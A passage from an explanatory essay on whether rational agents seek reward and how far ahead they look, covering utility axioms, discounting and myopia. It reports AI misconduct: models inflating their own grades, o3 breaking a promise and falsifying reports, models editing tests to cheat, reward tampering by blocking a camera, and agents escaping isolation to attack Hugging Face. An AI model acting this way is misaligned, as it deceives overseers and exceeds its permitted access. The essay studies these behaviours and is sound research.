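An agent that evaluates propositions doesn't need the search. It might start with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. If the first day passed without a press, the probability that it never will would rise to 2/3, and its expected utility would fall to about −3.3. After a second such day, they would be 4/5 and −6. Pressing the button now is always worth 10, so the agent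 presses it at once. Demski doesn't claim to have solved the deeper puzzles about procrastination. In more complicated cases, where waiting has some benefit, an agent could keep believing that it will eventually stop procrastinating, yet never stop.

A reviewer of the essay agrees that defining preferences in terms of physics is a problem, since the agent would have to rebuild its utility function whenever physics changed. But the reviewer thinks Jeffrey's theory only hints at a solution, because it doesn't specify what language the propositions are in or how their desirabilities should change as the agent learns. The reviewer also doubts that we need utility functions that no computer can calculate.

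These objections concern how an agent could put the theory into practice. They don't give a reason to think the agent's preferences must be about physical states. In Jeffrey's theory, Ann can value "I return the ladder myself" directly, without first translating it into a condition of the shed at six o'clock.

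## Whether rational agents seek reward

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task by its rewards and train the agent to maximise their total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this hypothesis as one of three assumptions that the field usually leaves unstated.

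The reward hypothesis concerns only the form of a rational agent's preferences, so it doesn't imply that the agent wants reward. We may be able to write an agent's preferences as a sum of rewards even if the agent has never received a reward. An agent that wants reward would also choose the reward over whatever the reward was for.

A robot that only twitches can maximize total reward without seeking it. If we assign 0 to every second of twitching and −1 to every second of keeping still, twitching throughout gets the highest total. The robot doesn't need to receive these numbers, and receiving them wouldn't change its behavior.

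### Rewards for single steps

There is a cheap way to turn a utility function over histories into rewards, which Bowling and colleagues mention before looking for a better one. We let the reward for each step be the change it makes to the utility of the history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Here h is the history so far, t is the new step (one observation and one action), and h·t is h followed by t. If three steps take the utility from 0 to 2, then 1, then 5, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to the final utility of 5.

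This works for any utility function over histories, but the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it, so we may need a complete memory of the history to calculate it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For any lotteries A and B over histories, and any step t,

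[1/(γ(t) + 1)] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1)] B ~ [1/(γ(t) + 1)] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1)] A.

Here t·A is the lottery A with t placed in front of every history, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may differ from step to step.

The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(t) is 1, which makes all the weights 1/2. Suppose A is a trip to the beach, B is a trip to the dentist, and t is an hour's wait. The agent compares two 50/50 gambles. The first gives it either the beach after the wait or the dentist immediately. The second gives it either the dentist after the wait or the beach immediately. The gambles differ only in which trip the wait delays, and the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

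We can derive a formula for the utility function from the axiom. If we replace each lottery by its expected utility and multiply by γ(t) + 1, we get

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A),

which we can rearrange as

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

So when we put the same step in front of two futures, the difference between their utilities is multiplied by γ(t). The step can shrink the difference or remove it, but it can't reverse it. Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and give it a utility of 0. If A is a single history h, and we write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone, we get

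u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The left side is the utility of a history that begins with t and continues with h. On the right, r(t) is the reward for the first step, u(h) is the utility of the rest, and γ(t) is the weight on u(h). We can split u(h) in the same way until only rewards for single steps remain. Bowling and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a utility function of this form represents them.

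The tea robot's score fits the formula with γ(t) = 1. The last step of its walk earns 10 − 1 = 9. Adding the step before it gives −1 + 9 = 8, and the total for all seven steps is 3, as before. If γ is 0, nothing after the step counts, which suits a task that has ended. A constant γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight, and a higher γ means a more patient agent. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) lets γ vary with the state and action and even exceed 1, as long as the agent eventually discounts the distant future.

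### Wanting something to happen exactly once

Suppose we want a robot nurse to give a patient one pill. A history is worth 1 if the robot gives exactly one pill in it, and 0 otherwise. This is a utility function over histories, so the robot's preferences satisfy the four axioms.

Let p be a step in which the robot gives a pill. A history with only that step is worth 1, so r(p) = 1. A history with two such steps is worth 0, so the formula requires

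0 = u(p·p) = r(p) + γ(p)u(p) = 1 + γ(p),

which makes γ(p) equal to −1. But γ can't be negative, and at −1 the axiom would have us divide by zero. The difficulty is that the first pill reverses the robot's preferences about what comes next. Before it, giving a pill is better than not giving one, and afterwards it is worse.

Allowing γ(p) = −1 would help only if the robot could never give more than two pills. For three pills, the formula gives 1 − u(p·p) = 1 − 0 = 1, but that history should be worth 0. The robot would be satisfied with any odd number of pills. Choosing different utilities doesn't help either. If one pill is better than none, r(p) is positive, and if one is also better than two, γ(p) must be negative.

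We can repair this by adding memory. Suppose the robot can see a chart that records whether it has given no pills, one pill or more than one. We then use these rewards, with γ = 1 throughout:

- 1 for giving a pill when the chart records none,
- −1 for giving a pill when it records one,
- 0 for everything else.

The total is 1 after one pill, and 0 after two, three or more, which is what we wanted.

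To use the chart as memory, somebody has to know in advance what it should record, and each item recorded multiplies the number of situations the robot has to learn about. A chart for 20 medicines, each of which the patient should receive once, has 3²⁰ possible readings, or about 3.5 billion. In the worst case, the chart has to contain the whole history. The reward also depends on the chart being right. If a robot that maximised its total reward could reset the chart after every pill, it would collect a point for each pill.

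The agent doesn't have to keep the memory itself. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to rewards from a designer, who may observe things the agent can't, such as the tea on the carpet behind the robot. The designer's preferences then have to satisfy the axioms, and the agent only receives the rewards.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

David Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward if we aren't allowed to change the states. One type of example resembles the pill. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, whatever it does, and presses a left or a right button in each. We accept either policy that presses different buttons in the two rooms, but not a policy that presses the same button in both.

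A Markov reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of room and button. The two acceptable policies together use each combination once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total value. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. If the robot remembers which button it pressed last, we can reward it for pressing the other.

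Their other type of example is a preference about what a policy would do in a room the robot never enters. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, because policies that differ only there produce the same histories.

Constraints on averages are harder to accommodate. Suppose we want the robot to bring the tea as quickly as possible, provided the chance of a broken cup is at most 10 per cent. Hurrying breaks the cup 20 per cent of the time and walking never does, so we prefer walking. Now suppose a coin toss makes the robot walk on heads, and we choose what it does on tails. If it hurries on tails, the overall chance of a broken cup is only 10 per cent, which we allow, so we now prefer hurrying because it is faster.

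This preference violates Independence, so no utility function represents it, and adding memory won't produce one. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and conclude that such constraints don't always count as goals in their sense. An engineer who has to meet a limit on breakages might instead conclude that the axiom is too strict.

Some goals that involve risk are easier to express with a Markov reward. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation in the total enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward gives it no reason to do this unless we add the first amount to what it can observe.

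### Reward as a training signal

Even if an agent satisfies all five axioms, r(t) is only a number we work out from its preferences, like the banana's utility of 0.7. In training, a reward is a signal that engineers send. Drexler distinguishes the training algorithm, the reward it uses, and the system it produces, which the phrase "reinforcement-learning agent" combines. The algorithm uses the reward to change the system. After training, engineers can delete the algorithm and stop sending rewards, and the system will still do what it learned to do.

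The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, known as REINFORCE, shows where the reward goes. After the agent takes action a in situation s and receives a total reward R, the algorithm changes the network's adjustable numbers θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which changing θ raises that probability fastest, and α scales the change. A large reward R makes the action much more likely next time, and a reward of zero changes nothing. R affects the size of the change, but the network never needs R as an input.

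In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents will probably not care mainly about reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An example is someone who would rather have the pleasure of pizza without eating any than eat pizza without the pleasure.

Suppose we train a robot to put litter in a bin, and we press a reward button each time it succeeds. The robot succeeds by recognising cans and moving its gripper, so training strengthens those abilities. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, which would make it more inclined to press it again. But its training has not made it want to press the button, and if it cares about clean floors, it has a reason to avoid acquiring that desire.

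That last reason holds only if the robot already has a goal for the floor and wants to keep it. Training the robot to bin litter doesn't guarantee this, since it may only have learned to put a can in a bin when it sees one.

Turner also considers the objection that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. He replies that if the robot gets a reward exactly when it bins litter, training selects just as strongly for binning litter. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people care about many other things.

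This reply is convincing when reward and success coincide, but often they don't. For example, an automatic grader may accept a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. An agent that wants the grader's approval then scores higher than one that wants to write a working program. Approval may also be the only thing that many training tasks have in common. Turner accepts that a broad mixture of tasks might therefore strengthen thoughts about reward, but he adds that it would also strengthen the rewarded activities.

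Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest expected reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps an estimate of every state's value and repeatedly raises the estimates for states that lead to high-value ones. A learner in the real world never examines every state, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner argues that if the theorems' conditions held for people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force us to go and take it.

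Turner later added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly rather than use a model of the world to plan. He thinks its main lessons apply more widely, but that the choice of algorithm might matter. He also admits that he hadn't analysed language models, which learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. This gap is important because that text includes discussion of rewards and graders, so a language model, unlike the litter robot, may already have many thoughts about reward that training could strengthen.

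### Agents that plan for reward

The case for expecting an agent to seek reward is strongest when the agent predicts how much reward each plan would bring and picks the plan with the most. Ring and Orseau examined such an agent in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They started from AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience, and gave it access to a "delusion box", which lets the agent replace its input from the world with anything it likes. They compared four agents that differ mainly in what they get utility from.

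| Agent | Source of utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward figure in its input | Sets the figure to the maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeker | Inputs that show it has reached its goal | Produces the shortest such inputs |
| Prediction-seeker | Predicting its next input correctly | Produces inputs that are easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids using it all the time, since its own messages teach it nothing about the world |

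For the reinforcement learner, we can estimate when it will start using the box. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent expects the maximum reward in a world without a box. So it will use the box at the latest when

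P > P·r̄ + (1 − P), or P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. Once the agent has set its reward to 1, it can lose reward only if something interferes with it. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its own code intact. They call their results "statements" rather than theorems, and support them with "arguments" rather than proofs.

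These results show what an agent would do if it chose plans by their expected reward, but Ring and Orseau wrote that rule into the agent. Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its reward, but he doubts that training produces anything like AIXI.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to close this gap with an argument about an agent that has to learn where its reward comes from. Suppose a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that the reward is the number on the box and that it is whatever number the camera sees. An agent that plans for reward has a reason to find out which is true, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the paper works, the agent will want to keep it there and stop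 anyone from removing it. This explains how an agent could come to tamper with its reward without being told that it can, but the argument applies only to agents that plan for reward.

### Judging observations by a fixed utility function

Daniel Dewey, also writing in 2011, compared such an agent with one that receives no reward at all. It has a utility function U over histories, and judges every possible future by that function. If P(h | a) is the probability of history h after action a, the two agents choose the action with the highest value of these sums over histories:

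- reward maximiser: Σ P(h | a) · (total reward in h)
- observation-utility maximiser: Σ P(h | a) · U(h)

Suppose the tea robot could rewire its score counter so that it always shows 100. The reward maximiser predicts a reward of 100 at every step and judges rewiring by the total. The other robot makes the same prediction about the counter, but judges the result by its present U. If U gives a high value to histories in which people get their tea, a history with a rewired counter and no tea gets a low value, however high the counter reads.

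Both robots satisfy the four axioms, because each maximises the expected value of a function over histories. The reward maximiser's function adds up the reward figures in the history, so it is a special case of U.

A fixed utility function doesn't by itself prevent self-deception. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker has a fixed utility function that depends only on the agent's inputs, so the agent can satisfy it by forging them. A utility function over full histories can do better, because the history also includes the actions the agent used to program the delusion box.

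Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its inputs. With this approach, if the robot believes the tea is still in the kitchen, a forged picture of a cup on the desk doesn't raise its utility. But the model has to be accurate, and somebody has to specify which of its features matter.

Dewey suggested that an agent could also start out uncertain about its utility function and learn it from evidence, such as what people say they want. But such an agent might find it easier to change people than to satisfy them. Hibbard proposed that the agent judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at a different time, so that it can't improve its score by making future people easier to satisfy.

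### Experiments on trained models

We can test whether training produces models that pursue their reward, but high scores alone aren't enough evidence. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports training two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks where the models graded their own answers. When the grades determined the reward, the models gave themselves much higher grades without becoming correspondingly more accurate, especially on summaries. When the grades no longer affected the reward, the models inflated them less but remained somewhat overconfident.

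We would expect this even if neither model wanted anything. Giving a high grade led to reward, so training made it more common, just as training made the litter robot bin more cans. To find out whether a model is pursuing reward, we need to change what it believes about the reward and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at four points during reinforcement learning and without any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of building lists in the Python programming language, while users prefer a longer one. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and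 measured the difference in how often they used the compact style:

gap = rate(grader prefers it, users don't) − rate(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers repeated this for two other points of style. They also repeated it with OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law in place of the users or the grader.

The researchers gave the parties conflicting preferences because, in earlier trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required the compact style and reasoned that the leadership would support the law. A model that learns only what the grader prefers might similarly conclude that users want the same thing, and follow the grader's preference for the users' sake. The researchers also left the preferences out of the prompt, because models sometimes recognised stated preferences as a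 test and chose what they thought the tester wanted.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method always identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing preference for the grader. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

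In the o3 versions, the average gap in favour of the grader across 14 sets of tasks grew during training. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on the short tasks but weaker and less consistent on some others.

The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

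| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken the promise at close to the higher rate before it read any of the documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty therefore accounted for most of the effect. A second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to avoid a bad result, showed the same pattern.

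The researchers also used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the list-building choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the cheating version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. None of the documents mentioned this form of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

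Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that cheating does not prove reward-seeking. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without thinking about a grader, and a model that does think about the grader may behave well because it expects good behaviour to be rewarded. They also report that when a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, and a stray piece of text indicated that a grader would reward an even one, the model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

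That answer looks like the choice in Turner's definition, which is to take the reward without completing the task. But it comes from a single transcript that the researchers picked as an illustration, and their measurements show something weaker than his definition requires. A model that follows its beliefs about the grader may be using the grader as a guide to what it is supposed to do. Turner's definition requires the model to choose the reward reliably even when it knows that this isn't the task. The promise-breaking results come closer, since the model had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and it sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning.

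The growth during training was observed in one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. But it is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it thinks the grader wants, which Turner's argument gave us reason to doubt. The researchers compared versions of a model from different stages of training, and didn't need to ask whether either version satisfied the axioms.

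Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both would try to please a grader that was watching. If the grader stopped watching for good, a model that sought approval only to protect another goal would have no further reason to behave as the grader wanted.

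## How far ahead a rational agent must look

The fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues allows γ, the weight on later rewards, to take any value from 0 to 1. The four expected-utility axioms don't involve time, so timing matters only if we include it in the outcomes, as in "an apple today" and "an apple next year".

Suppose an agent values some good, and we offer it 1 unit now or 10 units after 20 steps. If the agent has a constant discount factor γ, it multiplies the value of anything t steps away by γᵗ.

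| Discount factor | Value now of 10 units after 20 steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.22 | Waits |
| 0.8 | 10 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.12 | Takes 1 unit now |
| 0 | 0 | Takes 1 unit now |

Waiting is better once the discount factor is above about 0.89. We can use these values as utilities, with 1 for the unit now, and work out each agent's choices between lotteries as we did with the fruit. All three agents satisfy the axioms, but they choose differently. The first will give up a unit now for a more than 82 per cent chance of the later payment. The second will give up a certain later payment for a 12 per cent chance of a unit now, and the third will give it up for any chance of a unit now, however small.

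An agent that cares only about the translation it is working on satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and so does one that cares only about how many trees are standing in the year 3000. The second agent may have to plan centuries ahead, but it would clear every forest in 2900 if that left one more tree in 3000.

### What stationarity adds

We need an axiom about delay to get a definite attitude to time. Tjalling Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) showed that a few simple conditions on preferences over an endless future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of plans. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) fixed some technical problems in his analysis.

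In their version, the agent compares programs. A program x = (x₁, x₂, …) lists what the agent consumes in each period, without end. If α is one period's consumption, αx is the program that starts with α and then continues with x, one period late. Stationarity requires that, for all α, x and y,

αx ≿ αy if and only if x ≿ y.

If two programs begin with the same breakfast, the agent can ignore the breakfast and compare the rest as if it started today.

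A second condition says that trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what comes later. This fails for someone who wants pizza tonight only if there will be none on the third night. Bleichrodt and colleagues add Completeness, Transitivity and some technical conditions, including that what happens in the first period matters and that the sufficiently distant future has little effect. An agent meets all these conditions if and only if it ranks programs by

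u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …, where 0 < ρ < 1.

This is exponential discounting. To see where the powers of ρ come from, suppose the agent values a program by a weighted sum w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + …. Putting α in front of two programs adds the same amount to both and shifts their original outcomes to the next weight. This leaves the ranking of every pair unchanged only if each weight is the same multiple, ρ, of the one before. If the first weight is 1, the rest are ρ, ρ² and so on. Because the programs never end, ρ must be below 1. At ρ = 1, an apple every day and a banana every day could both have infinite totals, and we couldn't rank them by their sums.

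The best-known way of adding an attitude to time yields an agent that cares less about the future than the present, but its conditions don't fix how much less. They permit an agent that halves the value of everything each second and one that reduces it by a millionth each century. They rule out a discount factor of 0, because an agent that cares only about the first period is indifferent between αx and αy even when it prefers x to y. They also rule out an agent that cares only about trees in the year 3000.

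But it is hard to see why a rational agent should satisfy stationarity. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz describes someone who likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. They had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and will certainly have some in nine days. So they prefer wine to no wine today, but no wine to wine in ten days. Those preferences violate stationarity, but when the tenth day comes, the person will still prefer no wine that day.

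### Keeping to a plan

That agreement is called time consistency, and it seems a more reasonable requirement. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz asked under what conditions a person who makes the best plan today will still want to follow it tomorrow, if nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose someone has 11 biscuits to last three days, gives the days weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and each day gets utility equal to the logarithm of the number eaten. The best plan divides the biscuits in proportion to the weights, which gives 6, 3 and 2. The next morning 5 biscuits are left. The second day is now the present, so it has a weight of 1 and the third day has a weight of 1/2. The best plan is now to eat 3⅓ biscuits and leave 1⅔ for the third day, which is less than the 2 originally planned.

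With 7 biscuits to eat over three days and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the plan is to eat 4, then 2, then 1. On the second morning 3 are left, the weights are 1 and 1/2, and the best plan is still to eat 2 and then 1. Strotz proved that if a day's weight depends only on how far away it is, people are certain to keep choosing their original plan if and only if each further day multiplies the weight by the same factor, whatever that factor is.

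Weights can also depend on the calendar date. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and this reason doesn't get stronger as the day approaches. A weight that depends on how far away a day is usually changes as that day approaches, and an agent whose weights change in the wrong way can lose money.

An agent that values a payment at amount/(1 + delay), a form of hyperbolic discounting, prefers 10 units now to 15 one step later, because 10 is more than 15/2 = 7.5. But at step 0 it prefers 15 at step 11 to 10 at step 10, because 15/12 = 1.25 is more than 10/11 ≈ 0.91. If it starts with a claim to 10 units at step 10, it will pay a small fee at step 0 to swap it for a claim to 15 at step 11. At step 10 the first claim is worth 10 to it and the second 7.5, so it pays another fee to swap back and ends up with its original claim, minus the two fees.

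An ordinary money pump exploits preferences that conflict at one time, and this agent has none. Its preferences obey all four axioms with one utility function at step 0 and with another at step 10. The axioms don't constrain how the two functions are related.

An agent that foresees the second swap won't pay for the first. It then ends up with 10 units at step 10, although at step 0 it prefers the 15. It would therefore pay up to 1.25 − 0.91 = 0.34 units now to have someone stop it from swapping back. Strotz calls this strategy precommitment and gives the example of Ulysses, who has himself bound to the mast. He thinks conflict with one's later self is not obviously irrational, provided one takes the conflict into account.

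### Consistency without patience

The loss can be much larger than two fees. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that can collect a single reward at any step it chooses. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent gives equal weight to rewards at the present step and the next one, and ignores all later rewards. At the first step it decides to wait for 2/3. At the second it decides to wait for 3/4, and it continues this way forever, so it never collects the reward.

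An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 does better. At the start, it values the first four rewards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.61 and 0.58, so it plans to collect at the third step and does so. An agent with a factor of 0.5 is just as consistent, but it collects 1/2 immediately. An agent with no discounting has no best plan, because waiting another step always increases the reward slightly. If it keeps waiting for that reason, it too ends up with nothing.

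Lattimore and Hutter let the weights depend on the agent's age as well as on distance, and prove that an agent keeps its plans in every environment if and only if its weights on future dates at each later step are proportional to the ones it started with. Their examples include these:

| Kind of discounting | Weight at step k on a reward at step t | Keeps its plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t is before step m, otherwise 0 | Yes |
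| Constant horizon | 1 if t is fewer than H steps away, otherwise 0 | No |
| Exponential | γᵗ | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |
| Power | 1/tᵝ, with β above 1 | Yes |

In the hyperbolic formula, a larger κ means a more short-sighted agent. The theorem's only condition on the starting weights is that they allow a best plan to exist. An agent could put all the weight on Friday or all of it on the year 3000 and be consistent, as long as it never moved the weight to another date.

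Whether an inconsistent agent becomes more patient when it repairs itself depends on which inconsistency it has. An agent that could rewrite itself at step 0 would want to freeze the weights it gives to future steps at that moment. The hyperbolic agent gives steps 10 and 11 nearly equal weights at step 0, so once those weights are frozen it will wait for the 15 units, and it will become more patient as it ages. An agent that always cares about the next 20 steps would freeze a horizon that ends at step 20, so at step 19 it would hardly look ahead at all.

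An agent that discounts future rewards can look incompetent to an observer who counts all rewards equally. Lattimore and Hutter mention the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. An exponential discounter eventually stops experimenting, because the benefits of better information would come too far in the future. It may then settle on an inferior machine, and its shortfall against the best machine keeps growing. The observer counts this as a loss, but the agent values those later winnings too little to keep experimenting for them.

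### What has to stay the same

Strotz's result assumes that the weights depend on how far a date is from the present. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, calls this kind of assumption time invariance, meaning that an agent's preferences between payments at given delays are the same whatever the day of choice. He proves that any two of time invariance, stationarity and time consistency imply the third. Suppose someone prefers $10 now to $11 in a week. By time invariance, in a month they will prefer $10 then to $11 a week later. By time consistency, they must already prefer $10 in a month to $11 in a month and a week, as stationarity requires.

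Schwarz's wine drinker seems to have unchanging tastes and consistent plans, so the proof appears to make their preferences stationary. Schwarz answers that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it requires the same preferences about "wine today" on different days, regardless of whether there was wine the day before. The drinker's preferences don't change if we describe them over whole histories, including the past, but time consistency then no longer implies stationarity.

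Halevy also tested the three properties on economics students in Vancouver. They chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and between the same amounts with a delay of several weeks added to both. When those weeks had passed, they chose again. More than half of the 117 students in the main experiment were time consistent. Only three quarters of these students had stationary preferences, as did about half of the inconsistent students. A constant discount rate on one day therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will stick to a plan, because the rate may change.

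### Agents with one task

The difference between a fixed lifetime and a constant horizon matters for proposals to make AI safer by making it short-sighted. LessWrong's *Myopia* describes a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises only for the current query or task and doesn't try to influence later ones. If the agent has one task and cares about nothing after it ends, it has a fixed lifetime and is consistent. If it cares about whichever task is current, its horizon moves. While translating one text, it would delete the dictionary it needs for the next if that saved a second, then want the dictionary back once it started the next text.

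Designers may accept this drawback because they want the agent to be indifferent to later tasks. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers an agent that imitates people and cares only about how well it imitates them now. Such an agent would never give someone an oversimplified plan to make that person easier to imitate later. But a short horizon doesn't make an agent harmless. The essay notes that the agent might see a person buying paperclips, wrongly infer that people simply acquire paperclips, and act on that inference.

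In a 2025 interview with the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher David Lindner described MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a way to train agents for a short horizon. Suppose an agent can disable a check at one step, which lets it collect an undeserved reward of 100 at the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0.9 credits the first action with 90 of those points. MONA doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier actions, so the first action earns only its own reward and the approval of a human overseer, who judges how promising it looks. The human looks ahead, and the agent has no incentive to scheme over several steps. Lindner accepts that it may still try to win approval by bad means within a single step.

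Engineers choose the discount factor used in training, but the trained system need not have the time horizon that factor implies, just as it need not pursue reward.

### Long tasks and distant goals

A goal horizon is how far into the future an agent cares about what happens. It differs from a task time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses to measure a model's competence. A task time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person.

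In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) estimated a task-completion time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR (March 2026) then corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

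These tests show that models can now finish jobs that take people a day or two. They don't measure a model's discount factor, because they don't offer it a choice between a benefit now and a larger one later. An agent's ability to plan or predict can extend further into the future than its preferences do, or less far. A program can compute tides for the year 2100 without having any preferences about that year, and someone who can't plan next week may care a great deal about their grandchildren's future.

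Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that competence and wanting nevertheless go together. AI systems at the time were poor at long tasks and didn't seem to want much, and he took these to be more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he means that a system brings about a particular result from many starting points and despite many obstacles, which we can observe from outside. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to say it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

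Soares argues that nobody can plan a long project completely in advance, because too much will go wrong. A system that finishes such projects must therefore notice each obstacle, get round it and return to the same target. He concludes that a system that succeeds at long tasks will want things, in his sense of the word. He adds that the target may not be the one its developers trained it on, and that an attempt to switch the system off would then be one more obstacle.

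The first part is persuasive and, as Soares acknowledges, close to a definition. The problem is the last step. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system might be very good at answering "Which action would best achieve X?" without being attached to X. We could ask it again after every setback, and it would keep finding ways to achieve X. If we then asked about Y, it would work just as well towards Y. Such a system can carry out a long task, and in Soares's sense it wants whatever the prompt names. But the worry about AI is that it may have wants that people can't change or test, and persistence within a task doesn't imply such wants.

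A chess program works towards checkmate whatever moves we make, but it does nothing if we tip over the board. People can likewise work out how somebody might rob a bank without wanting the money.

Soares's defenders have a good answer to part of this. If we connect Christiano's question-answerer to a program that asks it for the next action and carries it out, the combination pursues X persistently, even though the question-answerer alone doesn't. One defender also pointed out that Soares claimed only that a system able to plan so well will want something, not that it must want the particular thing it plans for. Neither reply settles how long the system will keep wanting it. A combination that drops X when its user closes the program has a task time horizon of hours or days and a goal horizon that ends with the task.

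Recent events support the part of the argument about obstacles. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had got round one obstacle, their intended isolation, by exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked. The agents were dangerously persistent, but they were apparently focused on the test in progress, and the episode is weak evidence that they cared about anything beyond it.

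### Selling the future

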